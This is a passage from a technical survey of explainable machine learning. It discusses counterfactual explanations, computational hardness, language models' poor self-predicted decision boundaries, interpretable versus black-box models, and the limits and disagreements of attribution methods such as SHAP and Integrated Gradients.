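Models trained on ordinary tabular data can also have isolated regions of unexpected output. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training example and the model's output stays the same along that path. If no such path exists, the counterfactual may depend on a quirk of the model that no real case supports. A doctor given such an explanation would have no past patient to compare it with.

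Laugel and colleagues measure the risk of unjustified counterfactuals around an input by drawing many random points no farther from it than the nearest correctly classified training example with a different output. They take the points to which the model also gives that different output and check which can be linked to a training example through a chain of short steps that never changes the output. Points that can't be linked this way are unjustified. In a demonstration with two features, a model made of three decision trees classified 98% of the test data correctly but assigned the wrong class to a small region that contained no training examples. The risk was high on several real datasets, and most leading methods did not distinguish justified counterfactuals from unjustified ones.

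An unjustified counterfactual is still true of the model, and a person whose data fell in the same small region of inputs would get that output. An engineer looking for faults would want to see it. But it is poor advice for the doctor or the loan applicant, because a slightly different case may fall outside that region, and the next version of the model may not have it.

Many methods therefore restrict the search to realistic inputs, as Dhurandhar and colleagues do with their autoencoder. Freiesleben mentions others that steer the search towards typical examples of the new class, allow only certain paths through the data, or copy regions from a real image with a different label. A more general version adds a second function that tests whether an input is plausible, and accepts only changes that pass the test.

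The explanation can mislead because its realism may come from this second function, or from a network that generates the images, rather than from the network that made the decision. Suppose a model uses only income and approves anyone with at least 0.5, and suppose that people's savings in the training data always equal their income. A generator that has learned this pattern would turn the refused applicant at (0, 0) into (0.5, 0.5). The applicant would conclude that she needed savings, although the model does not use them. In a photograph, a generator could likewise change the background, the lighting and an animal's shape together, when only one of them had affected the label.

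A program can catch some of these errors by undoing the changes one at a time and running the model again. Here it would find that (0.5, 0) also gets the loan. But nobody in the data has an income without savings, so the check relies on an off-distribution input, which the generator was supposed to avoid. The dispute over interventional and conditional Shapley values is also about whether to run the model on such inputs.

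### What better algorithms cannot fix

Some demands on counterfactuals conflict with each other, however good the search. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, list nine desirable properties and prove that no method can have all the properties in any of seven combinations. One of the seven consists of these three:

- **Success.** Every input gets at least one explanation.
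- **Novelty.** The explanation cites only values that differ from the input's own.
- **Strong validity.** Every input with the cited values gets a different output from the original, whatever its other values are.

The loan model shows the conflict if its only possible applicants are the four whose inputs are each 0 or 1. The applicant at (1, 0) gets the loan. The only values that would be new for this applicant are an income of 0 and savings of 1. Changing income to 0 would lose this applicant the loan, but an income of 0 doesn't guarantee a refusal, because the model approves (0, 1). Savings of 1 guarantee approval. No explanation therefore satisfies both novelty and strong validity. A method must return either nothing for this applicant or the weaker explanation "an income of 0, with everything else unchanged".

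Explanations of a whole class have a similar problem. Under one of the nine properties, they can cite only values that every member of the class shares. In the loan model, every refused applicant has an income of 0 and savings of 0, so those values can explain refusal. The three approved applicants have no value in common, so approval has no explanation of this type.

Amgoud and Cooper show that the properties lead to five types of counterfactual, two for whole classes and three for single inputs. Some types list the current values that would have to change, and others list new values that would change the output. Nearly all existing methods produce only one type, which gives new values for a single input.

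Finding the nearest counterfactual is also computationally hard for some models. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) review the proven results in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*. A program can find the nearest counterfactual quickly for a single decision tree. For ReLU networks the problem is NP-complete, so a fast method that always worked would also solve a large family of problems that have no known fast solution. If the change must also be plausible, as judged by a second network, the problem is just as hard even for a perceptron, a model with a single neuron.

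Artelt and colleagues prove that no fast algorithm can guarantee to minimize Wachter and colleagues' two-term total, even approximately, for every network. The proof assumes that P ≠ NP, meaning that for some problems a computer can check a solution quickly but cannot find one quickly. Most computer scientists believe this, though nobody has proved it. The algorithm cannot guarantee a total within a factor of 2ⁿ of the minimum, where n is the number of nodes in the network, and the same is true if the exponent is n² or any other polynomial in n. The result holds even for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and yes/no inputs. The proof builds on 3-SAT, a standard problem about whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of logical conditions.

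This result concerns the worst case and doesn't show that the search fails on the networks banks use. Artelt and colleagues note that quick methods without guarantees often give useful results. The result also leaves open the case of continuous inputs such as income, which Günther and colleagues' theorem covers. Still, although a counterfactual is sure to be informative when someone can prove it is the nearest, that proof may take too much computation for many networks.

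### Asking a language model about itself

Instead of searching for a counterfactual, users of a language model can ask the model what would have changed its answer. Earlier tests found that the counterfactuals models suggest usually do change the answer, but did not check whether a smaller change would have been enough. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested both. They gave seven models simple tasks, such as predicting from someone's age and education whether they earn more than $50,000. Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible inputs, so the researchers could run a model on all of them and find the nearest counterfactual for each one.

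When the models were free to suggest any change, they usually suggested a far larger one than necessary. The changes OpenAI's o3 suggested altered its answer every time, but on a heart-disease task they overshot the nearest counterfactual by an average of half the greatest possible distance. When asked what would make it predict a house price above $1.5 million, o3 gave the largest house the task allowed in 46% of cases. That answer is correct but almost useless, because it doesn't show how large a house needs to be to pass that price.

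When Mayne and colleagues asked models for the smallest change that would alter their answer, the changes were too small. On the income task, the average share of counterfactuals that changed the answer fell from 97% to 36%. Across all models and tasks, only 14.9% matched a nearest counterfactual exactly, and no model exceeded 32% on any task. Explanations with changes that are too small are worse than those with changes that are too large, because someone who relied on them would believe something false about the model.

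The researchers tested whether the models failed because their answers were too unstable to have a clear boundary, or because they were bad at measuring distance. The results counted against both explanations. When the researchers reworded the income task 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of its failed counterfactuals failed under every wording. In a separate test of distance, o3 picked the closest of four options in all 1,000 trials.

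A DeepSeek model's written reasoning gave a better clue. In 30 samples, it compared distances correctly but never tried to predict its own answer to the changed input, and it often wrote as if another model were making the decision. Telling it to predict its own answers only raised its success rate on house prices from 21.4% to 23.3%. Mayne and colleagues suggest that models don't learn this skill because training never rewards them for predicting what they would do in a separate conversation.

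All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones, but the more capable of the seven did not do clearly better. In a practical system, a program could rerun the model on each suggested change and discard those that don't alter the output. This would catch changes that are too small, but not those that are larger than necessary, such as a suggestion of the largest possible house.

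## The case for not relying on explanations of black boxes

All the methods described so far explain a black box that someone has already chosen to use. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people should instead use interpretable models, which they can follow directly, for decisions about bail, parole, loans or medical treatment. Other critics of explanation accept black boxes and hold that people can trust one without explaining it if they have tested it well enough.

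### Wrong somewhere

By an "explanation" Rudin means a surrogate model of the black box. Her argument has five steps:

1. If the surrogate matched the black box on every input, people could use the surrogate and discard the black box.
2. A surrogate that people use alongside the black box must therefore disagree with it on some inputs.
3. If it disagrees on 10% of inputs, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the person reading an explanation doesn't know whether it is that one.
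4. She therefore cannot trust the explanation, and without a trustworthy explanation she cannot trust the black box.
5. An interpretable model avoids the problem, because the rules that people read are the rules that make the decision.

The loan model shows that the third and fourth steps are the weak ones. The rule "refuse if income is below 0.125 and savings are below 0.25" agrees with the model on about 97% of applicants, but it wrongly predicts approval for half of the people the model refuses. Refused applicants are the most likely to ask for an explanation, so a fidelity of 97% is even less reassuring here than Rudin suggests. But whenever the rule predicts a refusal, the model refuses. An explanation that is wrong for some inputs can therefore be entirely reliable for others, and a lender can check which is the case for an application by running both the rule and the model on it.

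An explanation can also be incomplete without being wrong. "Everyone with an income above 0.25 gets the loan" is true of the loan model, and it is simpler than the model because it leaves out everyone with a lower income. Counterfactuals and sufficient sets are incomplete in the same way. Rudin's second step applies only to explanations that try to predict every output.

Rudin's objection that an explanation can give the wrong reasons for a prediction is harder to answer. COMPAS is a commercial system that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that their model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin points out that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model fitted to the scores can use race and predict them well even if COMPAS never uses it. Comparing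 the two models' outputs for one defendant may not expose the error, because the outputs may agree. She proposes calling such fitted models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) replies that interpretable models are also approximations, since they simplify the world, and that scientists learn from simplified models as long as they know where the models are inaccurate. This is a good argument for using surrogates to explore how a network behaves, but it is less convincing for a defendant, who needs to know the actual grounds of a decision to contest it. A rule list used to make the decision states those grounds exactly, even if it describes the world crudely.

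### What an interpretable model costs

People often accept a black box because they assume that a simpler model would be less accurate. Rudin calls this a myth, at least for tables of data with meaningful columns. Her best-known example comes from CORELS, a program that searches for the list of rules with the lowest total of:

(share of training examples misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ = 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it lowers the error by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County, Florida, CORELS took less than a minute to find the best possible list:

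- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the same data, this list has true and false positive rates similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error. A judge can easily see that the list ignores how serious the current crime is. COMPAS ignores it too, according to Rudin, but many judges may not know that.

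COMPAS is weak evidence about neural networks, however. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin thinks it would be interpretable if its owner published it, so the case is mainly about secrecy. Two of her other examples are more relevant. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicts defaults and then explain it. An interpretable model won one of the prizes, and Rudin reports no difference in performance between the interpretable and black-box models. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped her team find errors in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

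Rudin also has a theory of why accurate interpretable models should be common. When data is limited, many different models are usually almost equally accurate, and she calls these models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. The evidence is that very different algorithms often get similar scores on the same data. This makes it reasonable to look for a simple model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists for a particular task or that anyone can find it.

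Her main policy proposal does not depend on the theory. For certain high-stakes decisions, the law would forbid a black box whenever an interpretable model performs as well. A weaker version would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. Both versions would determine, for each task, whether an interpretable model performs as well.

### Prototype networks

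Rudin accepts that the choice of algorithm matters for images and speech, where the inputs are raw pixels or sound. For example, a short list of rules about single pixels will not recognise a bird. For such tasks, researchers have designed networks that produce an explanation as they compute the answer. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, warn that adding a part meant to produce numerical explanations does not ensure that the numbers mean anything.

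ProtoPNet, which Rudin helped to develop, classifies a photograph by comparing it with parts of training images. It selects these parts, called prototypes, during training. One might be the head of a typical blue jay. For a new photograph, it calculates how closely some region resembles each prototype, multiplies each similarity by a weight, and adds up the results for each species. Its explanation consists of the prototypes and the weighted similarities that determine its answer.

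Rudin reports that prototype networks are about as accurate as the black boxes they were built from, and *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of medical imaging, also describes ProtoPNet's accuracy as comparable. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025), which examines ProtoPNet and two successors, still describes building "truly interpretable" models with the accuracy of black boxes as an unresolved challenge. These assessments can all be true if prototype networks match black boxes in accuracy but are only partly interpretable.

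Users of prototype-based networks usually see only the few prototypes with the highest similarity. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) shows that these may not be enough to justify the decision. Suppose a bird's head contributes 5 points to species A and its wing 3, while its tail contributes 4 points to species B and its legs 3. A wins by 8 to 7. An explanation that shows only the head leaves out the wing, without which B would have won. The paper proposes finding a set of prototype similarities that guarantees the answer, much as a sufficient set of input features does.

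The similarities are harder to interpret. ProtoPNet compares lists of numbers that earlier layers compute, and those layers are as opaque as the ones beneath a neural-backed tree. A person who sees two birds' heads matched may assume that the match was based on shape when it was based on colour.

### Do the stated concepts carry the decision?

A concept bottleneck network first predicts concepts that people have named, such as "yellow throat" or "hooked beak", and then predicts the class from them. If the network gets a concept wrong, a person can correct it and see how the answer changes. The explanation is faithful only if the second stage uses what the concepts mean, but it can often use other information in the first stage's predictions, a problem researchers call concept leakage. Suppose two species both have yellow throats, but the first stage gives "yellow throat" a probability of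 0.9 for one and 0.8 for the other. The second stage can use this difference to tell the species apart, even though the concept is equally true of both.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage by how far a network's accuracy exceeds the best possible accuracy from the true concepts. If two equally common species share every concept on the list, the limit for telling them apart is 50%, so a network that scores 80% has 30 points of leakage. Some bottleneck networks exceed their limit.

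*Measuring What Matters* (2026) uses another measure, which is how much more information about the class the predicted concepts contain than the true ones. A standard bottleneck scored 0.052. A version that represents each concept by a longer list of numbers scored 0.098, as one would expect from the warning in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) that richer representations tend to leak more. The lowest score, 0.002, belonged to a type that predicts the class from the image instead of from its concepts. A low leakage score can therefore mean that the concepts play no part in the decision at all. (The scores come from a single training run of each network.)

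A more direct test is to replace the predicted concepts with the true ones. If the second stage relies on their meaning, its accuracy should rise or stay the same. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), accuracy rose for three types of bottleneck, including one that passes on only yes or no for each concept. It fell sharply for a fourth type, which learns without human concept labels. So decisions seem to depend on the stated concepts in some designs, but a user can't tell which designs these are from the explanations alone.

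Interpretable designs are less developed for language models. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, as of April 2026, researchers had tested most of these designs only at small or moderate scale and did not know when the built-in constraints reduce performance. If no equally accurate interpretable model exists for a task, Rudin's proposed law would permit the black box, and people would still have to decide whether to trust it.

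### Trust through testing

Doctors already trust many things they can't explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they are still not sure why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also misled them. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that this was false.

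Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend medical AI on similar grounds. In their view, called computational reliabilism, a doctor is justified in believing an algorithm's result if the algorithm produces trustworthy results most of the time. A doctor could trust a calculated dose of chemotherapy, for example, without following the calculation. The evidence of reliability comes from four sources:

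- comparing the algorithm's results with known solutions and experimental data
- checking whether the results depend on arbitrary features of the model
- its record of success and failure in earlier use
- the judgement of experts

They also argue that explanations cannot replace this evidence. If a program draws a decision tree to show how a skin-cancer network works, a doctor needs some reason to believe that the tree matches the network. If the program is opaque too, the doctor has the same problem with the program as with the network. This objection applies to many post hoc explanations, but not to a rule list that makes the decision itself, or to counterfactuals, which people can test on the network.

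Durán and Jongsma argue that a reliable result doesn't settle what to do. Suppose an algorithm warns that a premature baby is at high risk of sepsis, a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because of the side effects. Both groups can accept the warning and still disagree about which risk is worse.

If testing is enough, choosing a less accurate model because it is interpretable could lead to avoidable deaths, and some writers have called this preference a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* replies that designers have a reason to build interpretable systems because clinicians may prefer them to more accurate black boxes. This reply is somewhat persuasive, because a more accurate system doesn't help patients if doctors won't use it.

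### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Tests can show that a network is reliable for one purpose, but people may then use it for another without realizing it. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than the alternatives, but rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. This was true in the data, because hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the predictions to decide who could go home would have put these patients in danger. A reliabilist can fairly reply that nobody had tested the network for that decision. But someone has to notice the difference between predicting deaths and deciding who can go home, and a readable model makes that easier.

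A network can rely on wrong reasons that no amount of ordinary testing will reveal. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, imagine two networks that diagnose a disease from X-rays, one using signs of the disease and the other using the way the patient is positioned. If sick and healthy patients are positioned differently in every hospital where anyone can run a test, the two networks give the same answers on every test. Adding another hospital helps only if patient positioning doesn't follow the same pattern there.

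A single sick patient positioned like a healthy one would be enough to tell the networks apart. The ordinary data contain no such patient, so researchers would have to alter an image to create one, or look for a ward where staff position everyone the same way. They would do this only if they already suspected that positioning mattered.

A faithful explanation could give them that suspicion, since the two networks rely on different things even though their outputs agree. This is an advantage over testing alone, and researchers have used saliency maps to help find shortcuts in medical images. But Oh and Jin point out that a map marks a shortcut the same way it marks a diseased lung. Someone who knows about X-rays has to tell them apart.

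### Learning about the world from a model

Scientists often want to learn about a disease or the climate from a network, beyond getting accurate predictions. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that the usual obstacle to such learning is a lack of evidence connecting the model to the world, which she calls link uncertainty, rather than the model's opacity.

She starts with a simple model by the economist Thomas Schelling. Two kinds of coins occupy a checkerboard, and a coin moves if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind. The board ends up segregated. People can learn from this that mild preferences could segregate a city, even if they don't know how a program carries out the moves. To find out whether such preferences did segregate a real city, they would need evidence about why its residents moved, which they couldn't get by inspecting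 the program more closely.

Sullivan then compares three deep networks that she considers equally opaque:

| Network | Evidence linking it to the world | What people can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Classifies moles as cancerous or healthy | Strong: doctors already know that a mole's appearance is related to cancer | Why a particular mole needs a biopsy |
| Predicts 78 medical problems from hospital records | Partial: it may rely on doctors' earlier decisions to order tests | Which correlations deserve further study |
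| Guesses sexual orientation from dating-site photographs | Very weak: grooming and photo conventions may explain its success | Almost nothing about the origins of orientation |

Opacity is the same in all three cases, so it cannot account for the difference in what people learn. *Two Dimensions of Opacity and the Deep Learning Predicament* (2021) disagrees with Sullivan and holds that trained networks are instruments for prediction that do not explain. Sullivan's own account also requires knowing roughly what a network uses, as part of the evidence for the link between the network and the phenomenon it models. She relies on saliency maps to rule out networks that use a stand-in for the real cause, such as snow in a classifier of dogs and wolves.

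Oh and Jin argue that even a perfectly reliable network with a perfectly faithful explanation would not be enough to show how a phenomenon works. Reliability is a match between the network's outputs and what happens in the world, and faithfulness is a match between the explanation and the network. Neither requires the network's inner workings to match the world's. For example, the networks f₁ and f₂ give identical outputs by different steps. If some natural process worked like f₁, a scientist who had trained f₂ would have a perfect predictor and could have a perfectly faithful explanation of f₂, but would be wrong about how the process works.

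Oh and Jin conclude that explanations of reliable networks can suggest hypotheses if scientists also use outside evidence, such as established theory or experiments on the phenomenon itself. Scientists need such evidence with interpretable models too. The rule list for predicting arrests visibly uses age and prior offences, but Rudin cautions that a variable's importance in such a model does not show that it causes the outcome.

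## Is there one correct account of which inputs mattered?

For the loan applicant with full income and full savings, the gradient is (0, 0). With (0, 0) as the baseline, Integrated Gradients gives (2/3, 1/3) and Shapley values give (1/2, 1/2). All three calculations are correct, so we can't choose between them by checking the arithmetic. Either some of these methods fail to show which inputs mattered, or "mattered" means something different for each method.

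### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies who used methods such as LIME and SHAP in their work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. They counted it as disagreement when the methods gave different top features, ranked them differently, or differed on whether a feature counted for or against the prediction. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. They did not count differences in the scores themselves, which 24 thought were not comparable anyway.

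Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into six measures. Suppose one method's top three features are income, savings and age, and another's are income, age and debts. The lists share two of three features, so their feature agreement is 2/3. Only income has the same position in both, so their rank agreement is 1/3. Two stricter measures also require the signs to match, and the last two compare how the methods order features the user has chosen.

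The researchers then compared six methods on tables, news text and photographs. For a neural network that predicted COMPAS risk scores from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. On news sentences, most pairs put the same word in the same position less than 10% of the time. On photographs divided into patches, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score individual pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

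Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad measure slopes, while gradient times input and Integrated Gradients multiply slopes by the size of the input or its distance from a baseline. On the tabular data, the methods within each pair agreed strongly, but methods from different pairs disagreed.

Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations to see how they chose between them. The most common reasons were that one method had better theory behind it or was newer (33%), that one explanation matched intuition better (32%), and that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). Choosing by intuition favours plausibility over faithfulness. Of the fourteen participants who had met such disagreements in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the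 conflict, and two suggested measuring faithfulness.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the network in a way that controls how much explanation methods disagree. This could reduce confusion for users, but two methods can agree perfectly and still not give users the information they want.

### What a score does not reveal

Two small functions show how this can happen:

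f(x) = x

g(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.75)

The functions f and g are both 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the input x = 1, so every method that satisfies completeness gives x a score of 1 in both. But g rises to 1.5 at x = 0.75 and then falls. Raising x from 1 to 1.1 raises f to 1.1 and lowers g to 0.8. The score alone therefore doesn't show whether raising x would raise or lower the output.

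A score of zero can mislead too. The function h(x) = x + 2·ReLU(0.5 − x) has the same slope as f near x = 1, but it equals 1 at both the baseline and the input, so x gets a score of 0. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of clinical trials in which researchers invalidly concluded from Shapley values near zero that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival.

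Their main theorem generalises these examples. It covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. "Linear" here means that if a model simply adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone. The theorem also needs two conditions:

- The baseline must include some values outside the range around the input that the user is asking about.
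- The class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple straight pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition, but linear models do not.

Under these conditions, for any two ways a model might behave near the input, such as rising and falling, there is a model of each kind in which the feature gets the same score. No rule for interpreting scores can distinguish these two models. If a rule correctly identifies every falling model at least 70% of the time, there must be a rising model that it correctly identifies at most 30% of the time. Someone who ignored the score and said "falling" 70% of the time would do just as well, which is what Bilodeau and colleagues mean by "no better than random guessing".

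The theorem applies to two common tasks. One is recourse, where a person wants to know whether to raise or lower a feature to get a better output. The other is finding spurious features, for example by checking whether a diagnosis changes when someone alters a watermark on an X-ray.

The guarantee is about the worst case, so it doesn't show whether the scores work on networks that people actually train. To find out, the researchers trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and compared the scores with the effect of changing a feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, probably because the tasks concerned small changes, but all the methods were close to chance on images.

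The same paper offers the more direct approach of running the model on changed inputs. For f and g, a single run at x = 1.1 is enough. In general, the user needs a limit on how fast the output can change, because otherwise it could change only within a range too narrow for any test to find. Suppose a watermark covers ten pixels and the output can change by at most one unit per unit of input. About 20,000 runs with randomly altered pixels would then detect more than 90% of models whose output moves by over 1% when the pixels change by 5%, with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, so this approach works best for narrow questions.

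### What the user must already know

The gradient correctly predicts the effect of a small enough change, but it cannot be used to work out how small the change must be. For the loan applicant at (0.1, 0.1), the gradient is (2, 1). If her savings stay the same, the slope of 2 for income holds only until her income reaches 0.45, where the output stops rising.

Günther and colleagues, whose definition of an informative explanation ruled out many counterfactuals, prove similar results for gradients and SHAP. If a user knows only that a function is differentiable, its gradient at one input does not restrict its outputs for any finite set of other inputs drawn at random. Knowing that the function is almost a straight line does not help either, because tiny wiggles can give it any slope at a single point. The gradient becomes informative if the user also knows limits on the slope and on how fast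 the slope can change.

SHAP values depend on much more of the function, but the result is similar. An applicant's exact interventional SHAP values depend only on the average output and on the outputs for inputs that match hers exactly on at least one feature. If income and savings are continuous, another applicant will almost never have exactly the same income or savings. A decision tree of unlimited depth can therefore give other applicants any outputs without changing her SHAP values. The values become informative if the user knows a limit on the tree's depth.

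For the same rich classes of function, any finite number of gradients or SHAP explanations is still uninformative. This casts doubt on averaging SHAP values over a dataset to learn how a model works in general. Rules with exceptions are uninformative too. "Everyone with an income above 0.25 gets the loan" is informative even for trees of unlimited depth, but "99% of people with an income above 0.25 get the loan" is not, because any particular person could be an exception.

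Günther and colleagues suspect that a function has useful local explanations for every input only if it is already simple. Their view is close to Rudin's, although their remedy is to provide extra information, like that on an explanation card. They leave open whether many explanations could support conclusions that are very probable rather than certain.

### Scores and logical relevance

Relevance can also be defined logically. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, call a feature relevant to an output if it belongs to at least one sufficient set, meaning a minimal group of features that guarantees the output. Other features are irrelevant because they are never needed for such a guarantee.

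Shapley values can contradict this standard completely, as Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, show with two features that can each be 0 or 1. In one version, the model's output is −0.5 at (0, 0), 1.5 at (0, 1), and 1 whenever x₁ is 1. For the input (1, 1), x₁ alone guarantees the output, so x₂ is irrelevant. If all four inputs are equally likely, the average outputs are:

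| Known features | Average output |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.75 |
| x₁ | 1 |
| x₂ | 1.25 |
| both | 1 |

Learning x₁ first raises the average by 0.25, and learning it second lowers the average by 0.25, so its Shapley value is 0. Learning x₂ first raises the average by 0.5, and learning it second changes nothing, so its Shapley value is 0.25, even though x₂ is irrelevant.

Létoffé and colleagues present continuous and smooth models that have the same problem, in response to the possible objection that the example is contrived. Marques-Silva and Huang also checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes/no features. For at least one input, an irrelevant feature gets a nonzero score in 99.7% of these functions and the largest score in 1.9%. Each function has 16 inputs, and across all inputs of all the functions, an irrelevant feature has the largest score in only about one case in 630.

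Shapley values describe changes in the expected output, not the guarantees that sufficient sets describe, so Marques-Silva and Huang go too far in concluding that Shapley values are fundamentally flawed as explanations. In the loan model, income alone guarantees approval for the applicant at (1, 0), so savings are irrelevant. If all four combinations of 0 and 1 are equally common, the Shapley values are 0.375 for income and −0.125 for savings. The negative score makes sense because learning only that an applicant has no savings lowers the expected chance of approval from 75% to 50%. A score of zero for the feature that guarantees the output is harder to defend, since most readers would take it to mean that the feature did not matter.

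Other misleading scores are errors. In *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (2026), an average of 47% of the inputs that SHAP marked as relevant had only zero-weight connections to the network's hidden layer, so they could not have affected the output. Exact interventional Shapley values for these inputs would be zero. SHAP probably gave them nonzero scores because it estimated the values from a sample.

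### Useful but uninformative features

A network may need a feature that, on its own, carries no information about the target, which is what the network is trying to predict. Suppose one microphone records speech plus a background hum, x₁ = s + h, and another records only the hum, x₂ = h. Speech (s) and hum (h) are each 0 or 1, independently and equally often. A network can always detect speech correctly by calculating x₁ − x₂, even though x₂ alone carries no information about speech.

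The second recording contains no information about speech by itself. Without it, though, x₁ = 1 could be speech or hum, and the best possible accuracy falls to 75%. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor because the network uses it to remove unwanted variation from another feature. For the input (2, 1), with (0, 0) as the baseline, Integrated Gradients gives x₁ a score of 2 and x₂ a score of −1.

Whether x₂ should get a score depends on what the score is for. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposal by Wilming and colleagues that a feature can be important only if it is statistically associated with the target. This would suit a scientist looking for signs of a disease who does not want to spend years studying a suppressor. But a score of zero for x₂ would mislead an engineer considering removing the second microphone, and it would misrepresent a network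 that subtracts x₂. Conditional Shapley values, which are meant to reflect the data, do not satisfy the proposal either. For the input (1, 1), they give each recording −0.25, because x₂ helps predict speech once x₁ is known.

### Watermarks on cats and dogs

Clark and colleagues tested what attribution scores respond to. They trained image networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same 9,600 photographs. In one version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, so the watermark helped distinguish them. In another, half of the dogs and half of the cats had it, and in the third, no photograph did.

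Networks trained with the watermark as a clue learned to use it. They rated a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat 92% of the time when the watermark was still a clue, but only 79% of the time when it was equally common on both animals.

The researchers then applied five attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, to every test photograph with and without the watermark. For each resulting importance map, they divided the average importance inside the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. Whether the test photograph had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in this ratio, while whether the watermark had been a clue during training explained at most 3%. The maps highlighted the watermark even for networks that had never seen one in training, and they looked much like the output of an edge-detection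 filter, which does not use the network.

These maps may still be faithful. The networks trained without watermarks did somewhat worse on watermarked photographs, so the watermark evidently affected their outputs. But an engineer looking for shortcuts needs to know whether a network had learned to treat the watermark as a sign of a dog, and the maps could not show this. In a well-known 2019 case, layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted a photographer's watermark on pictures of horses, and the researchers concluded that the network relied on it. They may have been right, but given Clark and colleagues' results, the heatmap alone is weak evidence. Removing the watermark and running the network again would be a better test.

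### Different questions, different scores

Sarpong and Commey give a pluralist reply to the disagreement problem. They argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that asking which of two conflicting methods is correct is usually a mistake because methods with different assumptions may be measuring different things. For the loan applicant at (1, 1), the gradient gives the effect of a tiny change, while Integrated Gradients and Shapley values divide the difference from a baseline in different ways.

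Even under pluralism, a score can be wrong, because once the assumptions are fixed there is a correct value that an estimate can miss. Sarpong and Commey therefore propose a way to investigate disagreements. The user first checks that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same features, then compares their baselines and definitions of absence, and then measures each method's approximation error by running it with more samples or steps. The methods really disagree only if all of these match.

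Sarpong and Commey concede to the critics that, without strong further assumptions, a score does not show whether a feature caused the output, how much the output would change if the feature rose by one unit, or which features matter most in the world outside the model. Many people want explanations in order to learn these things. The reply also leaves users to choose a method that answers their question. This is easy with occlusion, which shows what the output would be without a feature. It is harder with Shapley values, because few loan applicants want to know their income's average contribution over every order in which the features could be added.

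## Can faithfulness be measured?

Even when a score is correct under its method's assumptions, it can be unclear whether the method describes the network being explained. Researchers can't look up the correct explanation, so they test explanations indirectly. They randomize the network's weights, remove the highest-scoring features, build networks whose workings they know, observe activity inside the network, or change the input slightly. Sundararajan and colleagues doubted that an experiment could distinguish a bad explanation from odd behaviour by the network, and the same doubt arises in most of these tests.

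### Scrambling the network

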